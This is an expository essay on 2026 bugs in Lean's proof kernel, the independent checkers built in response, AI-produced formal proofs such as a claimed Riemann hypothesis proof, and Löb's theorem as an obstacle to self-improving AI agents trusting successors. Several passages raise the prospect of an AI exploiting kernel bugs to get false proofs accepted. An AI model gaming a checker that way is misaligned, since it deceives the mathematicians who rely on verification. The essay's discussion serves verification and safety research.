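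| The kernel did not reject certain unclear expressions | Selsam | nanoda accepted the false proof |
| A memory counter could overflow | Selsam | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

The third bug came from a shortcut. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones, so it might accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c. To save time, the kernel stored its positive results by putting equal expressions in the same group. Once a, b and c were in one group, it would accept a = c, even if it had rejected it earlier. The new answer was correct, but a carefully built definition could exploit the change to make the kernel's rules for that definition conflict with each other. The developers replaced the groups with a plain list of the pairs already tested.

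The memory bug was in Lean's runtime (the code that runs beneath any Lean program), not in its logic. The runtime counts how many parts of a program are using each piece of data. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, someone could push this counter past its limit, corrupt the data and obtain a proof of False. The September notes also list a higher minimum version of the arithmetic library GMP, because older versions have bugs that could lead Lean to wrong results in rare cases. The kernel's few thousand lines of code therefore depend on a lot of other software.

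All three of Selsam's August bugs needed deliberately constructed input. They are no threat to a mathematician who writes and checks her own proofs, but they matter to anyone who receives proofs from strangers or from an AI with a reason to get a proof accepted. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who helped with the repairs, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

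### How much belongs in a kernel?

The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, who developed Isabelle, thinks Lean's designers invited this trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that the kernels of Lean and Rocq do too much, because they include rules for defining complicated types of data and functions. He borrows Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of theft over honest toil. In set theory or the simpler logic of HOL Light, a designer assumes only a few principles and derives the rest. This is slow work, but the derived parts lie outside the kernel, so a mistake in them can't produce a contradiction.

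Paulson also thinks stored proofs are a useless burden. Milner had shown that a system could do without them. Supporters say that stored proofs allow an independent check, but Paulson knew of no case in which such a check had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and in the Collatz case the check had failed when somebody needed it. He admits that Isabelle has had bugs too. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof that it works correctly.

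Paulson's claim about independent checks, published on July 30, was out of date within two days, when de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the additional mistakes from Selsam's first search. It later caught two of the false proofs from August. These were test cases that researchers had built to attack the kernel, so Paulson could reply that nobody had relied on the errors. But nanoda accepted another of the August proofs, which supports his view that a second checker can fail along with the first.

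De Moura's better argument is about isolation. An LCF-style system protects its theorems from other code in the same program, so its guarantee depends on the programming language and the memory of the running process. A stored proof can go to another machine, where a different program in a different language can check it without running any of the sender's code. The memory bug is a good example, since it could not affect kernels that did without Lean's runtime. (LCF-style systems can also record their steps for export, though they don't have to.)

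This reply does not answer Paulson's complaint about size. De Bruijn wanted both stored proofs and a simple checker, and Lean has met the first requirement much better than the second. A complicated logic makes independent kernels harder to write, and makes the people who write them more likely to copy the original, as Carneiro did for nested types. Breitner thinks the worries about the logic of nested types were exaggerated and that the bugs were more likely to be in the awkward bookkeeping. Paulson would presumably answer that the bookkeeping is the problem, and that a kernel should not have to do it.

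In practice, the Lean developers have moved somewhat toward Paulson's position. In August, Breitner released *lean-inductive-models*, a tool that builds all of Lean's data types out of five basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold for them. This is honest toil in Paulson's sense, and the tool rejected the same two false proofs that nanoda did. Arthur Adjedj is now simplifying the rules of the kernel's logic, in what the developers call a renovation, so that people can write and validate checkers more easily.

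### A checker with its own proof

Even a simple checker may contain mistakes, so Breitner wanted one that came with a proof that it would never accept a false theorem. Carneiro had been working toward this with lean4lean for years but had not finished. On July 30 Breitner asked Claude, Anthropic's AI, to try something more modest, a program that would prove in set theory that each step was valid as it went along. After a few weeks the program could handle much of Lean's library, but the extra proofs made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it. His tool for data types came out of this attempt.

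He then returned to the more ambitious aim with con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) calls it the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of Lean's mathematical library in about 100 seconds, using roughly 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

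The proof interprets Lean's logic in set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each expression of that type becomes a member of the set. A true statement becomes a set with one member, and False becomes the empty set. Claude proved that whatever con-leche accepts can be interpreted this way. If con-leche ever accepted a proof of False, that proof would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members.

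This is a proof of relative consistency, like Gödel's for the axiom of choice. It assumes that the set theory used in the interpretation is consistent. Some such assumption is needed because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The interpretation follows Carneiro's earlier model of Lean's logic. Carneiro's work, with earlier results by Benjamin Werner, shows that this logic is consistent if and only if the usual axioms, ZFC, stay consistent when we add infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes that no ordinary construction can reach from smaller ones. Set theorists have studied them for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence, though not proof, that adding them is consistent.

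The official Lean kernel checked the proof, although bugs in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. A remaining bug would matter only if the proof happened to depend on it, and the bugs of 2026 were hard to trigger by accident. A skeptic can reduce the risk by rechecking the proof with nanoda or another independent kernel. Having con-leche check it would add much less, because that check would be reliable only if con-leche already were.

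It matters little that an AI wrote the proof, because the kernel should reject a wrong step from any author. People still have to read the definitions and decide whether the theorem states what they intended. They also have to consider that a capable author might exploit a bug in the kernel.

The proof also concerns con-leche's source code, which a compiler has to turn into machine instructions. To guard against faults in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used a tool named Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking method. Lean's and Rust's compilers are very unlikely to share the same fault, so if a compiler fault lets a false proof past one version, the other should reject it.

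Since October, Lean has come with four kernels besides its own: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command with the option "paranoid" runs them all on a user's proofs. The developers also maintain a public collection of checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena, which had 36 entries by December. In November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) listed con-leche and con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof.

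### Was this a revision?

Lean's users changed their standard of correctness in 2026. Before July, most of them treated acceptance by the official kernel as enough, and careful users added one external check. Afterwards the developers urged everyone to run several kernels on an exported copy of the proof. Their reason was that the official kernel had accepted a short file proving a contradiction, which any user of the old standard could weigh. The kernel was therefore not coherent, so the skeptic's argument that a coherent standard always comes out best by its own measure did not apply to it.

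As far as anyone can tell, old results survived. Con-leche accepts the whole library, so none of its 2.5 million lines depended on the bugs. The only files that failed were built deliberately to trigger the bugs, and the people who built them did not defend them. Kumar's disproof is also about as clear a case of a recognized error as any in the history of mathematics. Lean's developers had a fix ready in an hour, whereas Cauchy took 27 years to answer Abel.

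There are several checkers, but they are not fully independent. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche, so the two share a method and a specification. Lean4lean contains a copy of part of the official kernel, and con-leche runs on the same runtime. Nanoda is more separate, but it too accepted one of the August proofs. Con-leche's consistency proof is therefore more valuable than agreement from another checker, because it gives a reason to trust con-leche that doesn't depend on how many other programs agree with it.

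Record-keeping was better than in any of the earlier cases. The developers numbered each bug, said publicly which kinds of checking it affected, and made the Collatz exploit a permanent test for new kernels. Anyone with an old proof can run it through the repaired checkers. But this may become difficult because some projects are growing faster than the tools. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of a billion, and says the current way of running external kernels won't work at that size.

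Adding checkers only makes the standard stricter, but Adjedj is changing the rules of the kernel's logic, which is more delicate. As he does so, Breitner makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs its consistency proof to match. This gives the developers a test that no earlier reformers of mathematical proof had. If a new rule would allow a contradiction, the proof should be impossible to repair, and the developers would find out before adopting the rule.

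## What a machine check leaves open

In November 2026 several proof checkers accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read from beginning to end. A checker can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows the rules. People still have to decide whether the proven theorem is the one they had in mind, and whether they want a proof to do more than show that its conclusion is true.

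Eight days before that proof appeared, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. They come from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean processes all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
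4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, though this sometimes takes a lot of computing resources. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Judging whether the statements match, which is called statement fidelity, usually takes a person who knows both the mathematics and Lean.

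### Statements that look right

Buzzard gives a false formal version of Fermat's last theorem that looks correct at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but no proof of it would compile. A correct version would require a, b and c to be positive.

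A mistake that makes a statement false does little harm, since nobody will manage to prove it. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is worse. Suppose the author had required n to be at least 3 and accidentally also required it to be at most 2. No number meets both conditions, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

Anyone who knows Lean can spot such slips in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. When Buzzard wrote, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main library, Mathlib, did not yet contain. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions used to state that theorem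 take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

He thinks the proof in Axiom's code is the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the code defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the proof is no evidence against a definition so loose that it covers every simple group, which would make the theorem trivial.

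### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted its results into 372 groups, or about two papers per group on average. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results. Buzzard says that around 45 percent of the papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code, but he counts only 290 theorems with Lean code, perhaps because papers on the same problem sometimes share a formal theorem.

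In about 38 of those 290 cases, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive result but much less than the conjecture.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard traces the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three came with Lean code. This counts in favor of formal checking, although three papers are too few to prove much. Buzzard had no reason to expect the rest to fail his tests, but by mid-November nobody had run them systematically.

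### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a fluid that starts at rest can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the smooth solution breaks down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

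A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the theorem has to involve an outside force. The official description of the problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, has a version that allows such a force, and OpenAI proved that version. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". Lean can confirm that OpenAI proved the version it named, but not that this was the question mathematicians most wanted answered. (In November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with a lot of help from AI, proved that a singularity can form without any outside force.)

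Lean had not checked the written proof that OpenAI also published, though readers might assume it had. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, beginning with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, and suppose someone argues that p(x) is never negative for x ≥ −1, because p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and neither factor is negative there. The conclusion is true, but the argument contains two errors. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 while p(0) is 1, and the factor x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled.

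An AI that has to produce code that compiles will keep revising the code until the checker accepts it. If the written argument is wrong, the AI has to find a different one, and nothing in the process compares the new argument with the written one.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by the first m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. Both arguments split a function into waves and add up the contributions of all frequencies. As the frequency k grows, the contributions shrink like 1/k³ in the written proof and like 1/k⁴ in the Lean proof, and the faster decay requires one more derivative. Elsewhere, the paper bounds an effect of the pressure using only the size of a velocity difference, while the Lean proof uses a different argument that also depends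 on how steeply that difference changes.

Neither mismatch is a reason to doubt the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows it to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The functions in the lemma have derivatives of every order, so they have m + 5 derivatives as well as m + 4. But a mathematician who used the lemma elsewhere would be relying on a claim that Lean has not checked.

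They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. The task is formally harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. This result concerns the worst case, so we can infer little from it about how hard a typical paper is to translate. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid the problem, because somebody would have to check that translation too.

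### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

For a complex number s with real part above 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every other s except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given number can differ from a smooth estimate.

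On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study questions such as how many primes end in 7. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge did so because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 23 years to read at 30 pages a day. With no published written proof, there was nothing for the Lean code to mistranslate, and only the Lean statement had to match the hypotheses.

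Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the last line of this table holds whenever the others do.

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s : ℂ | s is a complex number |
| riemannZeta s = 0 | The zeta function is zero at s |
| ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1) | s is not −2, −4, −6, … |
| s ≠ 1 | s is not 1 |
| s.re = 1 / 2 | The real part of s is ½ |

The natural numbers here include 0, so n = 0 gives −2. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. The statement still depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but experts had examined that definition before anyone had a proof to defend. Mathlib also contains proofs of familiar facts about the function, such as that its value at 2 is π²/6.

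*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks made on the first day. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. Compiling alone would not be enough, because somewhere in the 17 million lines an author could define a function with no zeros and name it the zeta function. Lean users therefore wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems without proving them. Two programs, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly those statements. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files in use matched the official copies byte for byte.

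An author could also assume the result as an axiom, but for this proof Lean listed only its three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat related objects as a single one, as they do with ½ and 2/4. The third is a form of the axiom of choice. Someone who rejects choice can still accept the theorem if she trusts the rest of Lean's logic, because the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers, and by the kind of argument Gödel used, choice yields no new theorems about whole numbers.

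A kernel bug like the ones de Moura had described in August was still possible. Nanoda accepted an exported copy of the proof in 28 minutes, and a newer version of con-leche than the one that came with Lean accepted it in just over three. Lean4lean accepted the compiled files, though five of them first exceeded its step limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not yet support one data type in the proof.

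On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities went through Buzzard's four questions and declared full confidence in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the AI that found the proof, which made the checks less independent. But they published their logs and instructions, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude.

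On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it after about eight hours.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On November 25 Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition passed every check, including a five-hour run in which all six kernels accepted it. Because it reworks the same argument, it adds little independent evidence that the theorem is true, but it does show that most of the original's length was not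 due to the theorem's difficulty.

People had already begun to explain the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate is an upper limit on a sum over primes and their powers that holds on stretches arbitrarily far along the number line. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above ½, the sum would eventually exceed this limit. The function's symmetry about the line with real part ½ then rules out zeros on the other side.

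The estimate is much harder to explain. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof in the style of classical number theory, with the help of three AI systems. His 265-page draft of November 22 reduced the estimate to 13 hypotheses, none of which it fully proved. In late November, a mathematician could therefore follow how the estimate implies the theorem, but had to rely on Lean's check for the estimate itself.

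### The case for understanding

Alpöge's code meets the formal definition of a proof about as well as anything could, but it fails the practical definition that Bayer and colleagues describe because it is too long for anyone to be convinced by following it.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something mathematicians can understand and share. They think proofs are special because a reader can, in principle, go through one alone and see that it works, without taking anyone's word for the theorem. The ideas in a proof also grow out of what mathematicians already know and help them prove other things. A machine can check a formal proof without anyone understanding those ideas. De Toffoli and Duede admit that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and that many mathematicians regard formal proof as the ideal. But they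 suggest that the flood of AI formalizations may lead mathematicians to choose a new ideal.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a more personal version of the argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not *know* them until he has studied them and convinced himself. He borrows an example from David Bessis, in which someone tests the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points by trying to picture one that meets it in three. Failing to picture it shows them why the claim is true, an experience that a certificate from Lean does not offer.

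### The case for the certificate

In a passage quoted by Weatherall and Wolfson, the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad holds that a formal derivation "suffices to justify the informal claim". On this view, a reader's judgment is reliable only to the extent that it matches whether such a derivation exists. A proof checker tests that directly, and the record suggests it does so better than people. Kempe's argument convinced expert readers for 11 years, and Severi's did for about 15.

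Running a checker also differs from taking someone's word. Sutherland put the exported proof online, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and enough processors can run con-leche on it in under four minutes. They have to trust the software and the machine, but not Alpöge or Claude. Duede, writing with Davey, defended relying on a computer for the four-color theorem because people understood its steps, but did not defend relying on a neural network's verdict. A neural network found this proof, but the kernels that checked it apply a short list of rules that people wrote down and understand. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that understanding the rules of logic is not the same as understanding the reasoning. That is true, but it is a stronger objection to calling the file an explanation than to believing the theorem.

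Weatherall and Wolfson think that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. They cite Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could tell us whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent most of their methods while looking for proofs. Failed proofs can be valuable for the same reason. This view is compatible with Avigad's, since Weatherall and Wolfson deliberately discuss more than justification and he agrees that proofs have other virtues.

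### Tao's five stages

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides solving a problem into five stages. The first three are generating a proof, verifying it, and writing it up clearly. In the fourth, other mathematicians digest the proof, which means accepting it and using its ideas in their own work. In the fifth, the result enters the textbooks, often with a different and better proof. While proofs were scarce, mathematicians could reward whoever produced one and expect the other stages to follow. AI speeds up the first two stages much more than the others, so verified proofs will accumulate faster than people can digest them.

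Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results announced on November 20 by how well people had digested them. People could read the proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The new Navier–Stokes proof was technically readable but still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

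Tao adds that a write-up can be too polished. When he was young, he covered a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. An author's awkward passages show readers where the difficulty lies, and an AI may smooth them out.

Tao thinks that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. He also suggests that authors should not publish a result until they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By that rule Alpöge should probably have waited, but then nobody else could have started on the shorter version or the guides, which appeared within days. Tao's rule makes more sense for submitting to journals, which ask referees for their time, than for releasing code.

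### The Leiden Declaration and the Mathlib authors

In June 2026 a group of mathematicians and other researchers published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands the year before. The declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, makes 23 recommendations. It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, to try to find and credit the sources of their ideas, and to help reviewers by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs. It also says that credit and responsibility belong to people, not automated systems.

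More than 3,300 people had signed by the summer, but two prominent mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Thomas Hales, declined because of the passage on authorship. Michael Harris reports in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* that both consider the OpenAI model that found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026 to be the counterexample's rightful author. Gowers argues that if an AI finds problems, solves them and formalizes the solutions, a person has nothing left to take credit or responsibility for. Harris would reserve authorship for those who intend to be authors, and he thinks mathematicians will settle the matter politically because "author" is a social category.

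*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes how several contributors to Mathlib want nearly all of mathematics to be formalized, in libraries that people can use and with well-chosen definitions. When Math, Inc. produced an AI formalization of a theorem about packing spheres, the mathematicians already working on it found that cleaning up the code was harder than starting again. Avigad and colleagues expect Anthropic's proof of Fermat's last theorem to have little lasting value either, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem. They make an exception for the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result, which settled a real doubt about whether the result was correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

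### Where the disagreement is real

If mathematicians called a file like Alpöge's a certificate and kept the word "proof" for arguments that people can follow, De Toffoli and Duede could say that the Riemann hypothesis has a certificate but no proof yet. Someone who shares Avigad's view could say that the certificate makes it a theorem. They would be describing the same facts and could agree that somebody should now work out an explanation, so to that extent they disagree only about a word.

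They may still disagree about what a certificate entitles people to do. Mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". In 1990, for example, Eric Bach showed that under this hypothesis the Miller–Rabin test doesn't need random numbers, because if n is not prime, testing it with some number no larger than 2(ln n)² will show this. For a 100-digit n, a computer can try all of these numbers, roughly 106,000, and if none of them shows that n is not prime, then n is prime. Anyone who accepts the certificate can now drop the "if" and call the result of such a test a theorem. Someone who shares Friedman's view could use the result but would not claim to know it. The quarrel over authorship also has practical consequences, because prizes, jobs and blame depend on it.

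Accepting the Riemann hypothesis because of these checks revised the standard for deciding that a theorem is true. Tymoczko had worried about a proof whose cases nobody could survey, although anyone could follow its strategy. In November 2026, nobody had fully mastered even the strategy of the Riemann hypothesis proof. But people who insist on understanding can weigh the reasons for trusting the checkers. Friedman, for example, insists on it and believes what Lean verifies.

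The expectation that somebody will explain a theorem could drift more easily, because it has mostly been a habit, not a rule. Friedman complains that people treated OpenAI's October results as solved on the day they appeared. A reader who sees only that the paper on Lech's conjecture comes with Lean code will think Lean has checked the conjecture, when it has checked a corollary.

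## What a reasoner can prove about its successor

Before handing its work to a successor, which may be a later version of itself with different rules, a reasoner would ideally prove that whatever the successor accepts is true. Two theorems of logic rule out the simplest form of such a proof. For a related reason, the proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction had to assume set theory.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

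Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the natural numbers). A formal proof is a finite string of symbols, so we can code it as a number. "T proves φ" then becomes a statement about numbers, which T can express. Logicians write this statement as □φ, and they write ⊢ φ for the claim, made from outside T, that T proves φ.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a system T cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). Since anything follows from 0 = 1, T is consistent exactly when it doesn't prove 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□(0 = 1).

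Löb's theorem is more general:

If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, a formal theory T that contains enough arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. The theorem grew out of a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability in T is provable, and Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it always is.

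The proof uses three facts about □, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

1. Necessitation: if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ. If T proves something, it can also prove that it does, by checking the proof.
2. Axiom K: ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given proofs of "if φ then ψ" and of φ, we can join them into a proof of ψ.
3. Axiom 4: ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation stated inside T.

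It also uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves gives such an L for any φ.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | assumption |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | choice of L |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | line 2, necessitation |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | line 3, axiom K |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | line 4, axiom K |
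| 6 | □L → □□L | axiom 4 |
| 7 | □L → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □L → φ | lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | L | lines 8 and 2 |
| 10 | □L | line 9, necessitation |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 3 to 7 show that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. By the assumption in line 1, φ would then hold. So T proves "if L is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to L. T has therefore proved L, and φ follows.

Arbital's *Löb's theorem* derives Gödel's theorem from this. If T proved ¬□(0 = 1), it would also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because a false statement implies anything. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1.

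Neither theorem stops T from endorsing a specific proof. For any particular number m and statement φ, Peano arithmetic proves "if m codes a proof of φ, then φ". *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) calls this explicit reflection. If m does code a proof of φ, T can prove φ by following that proof. If it doesn't, T can prove that it doesn't, and the implication holds trivially. But T can't endorse in advance every proof that anyone might find.

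### The Löbian obstacle

Approval in advance is what a self-improving agent needs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action meets some condition, such as being safe. Say it does its proofs in T, and is thinking of building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It might reason as follows:

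1. The successor will take an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b is safe.
2. So for any b it takes, □(b is safe).
3. Therefore b is safe.

To get from the second line to the third, the agent has to prove □(b is safe) → (b is safe) for every action b the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions that it also proves safe. If T proved the implication for an action that would flood a city, it would also prove that action safe. So a consistent agent with true axioms can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can't even approve staying switched on until tomorrow if tomorrow's version will act on proofs that today's version hasn't seen.

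The agent could avoid the problem by predicting everything its successor will do, but then it would have no use for a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required a solution to respect what they called the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, that an agent must be able to trust a smarter successor without predicting its actions in detail. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, or they would have been world-class players, but they knew from its code that it searched for winning moves. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares use this example in *Vingean Reflection*, their survey of the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, announced the survey in *New report* (2015).

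In its summary of the survey, MIRI concedes that no real agent will act only on formal proof, but defends proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, add that an AI is likely to use some kind of formal logic when it needs very high confidence in a successor's code. This is plausible, since people already use formal verification when they need that much confidence in code.

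Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop after k steps. If the system proves, for all large k, that a statement about k holds whenever it has a proof of length at most k, then for all large enough k such a proof exists. The paper applies the theorem to programs that cooperate if they find a short enough proof that the other program will cooperate. When two copies meet, each copy's cooperation depends on the other's, and the theorem shows that both searches succeed if k is large enough.

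Another option is to give up one of the Löb conditions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L, and it proposes two replacements. Logicians have also found consistent systems that prove their own consistency, but these contain so little arithmetic that they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. An agent using one of these systems would have to give up a lot of ordinary mathematics.

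### Weaker successors and stronger systems

A system T can't prove its own soundness, but a stronger system can prove T sound. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus a reflection principle, the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true (strictly, a separate axiom for each form of statement). Let T₂ add the same principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor.

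Starting with a stronger system delays the end of the sequence but doesn't prevent it. We can combine all the systems T₀, T₁, T₂, … into one, T_ω, and an agent with T_ω can approve a successor at any finite level. But it has to choose a level, say a billion, and each later successor must be at a lower level than the one before, so the sequence still ends. Each successor can also prove less than the one before.

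Each system on this ladder proves more than the one below it. In his thesis, published in 1939, Alan Turing studied progressions in which each stage adds the statement that the previous system is consistent, continuing past the finite stages to T_ω and beyond. He showed that if every natural number has a property that a computer can check for any given number, then some stage proves that they all have it. Solomon Feferman extended this work in 1962, using a stronger reflection principle to show that every true statement of arithmetic has a proof at some stage.

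This does not overcome Gödel's theorem, because we still have to know that the stages are described correctly. We define an infinite stage with a program that lists the stages below it. Turing's program lists them properly only as long as it finds no number without the property, so to know that it describes a real stage, we would already have to know that every number has the property. There is no mechanical rule for deciding which descriptions to trust.

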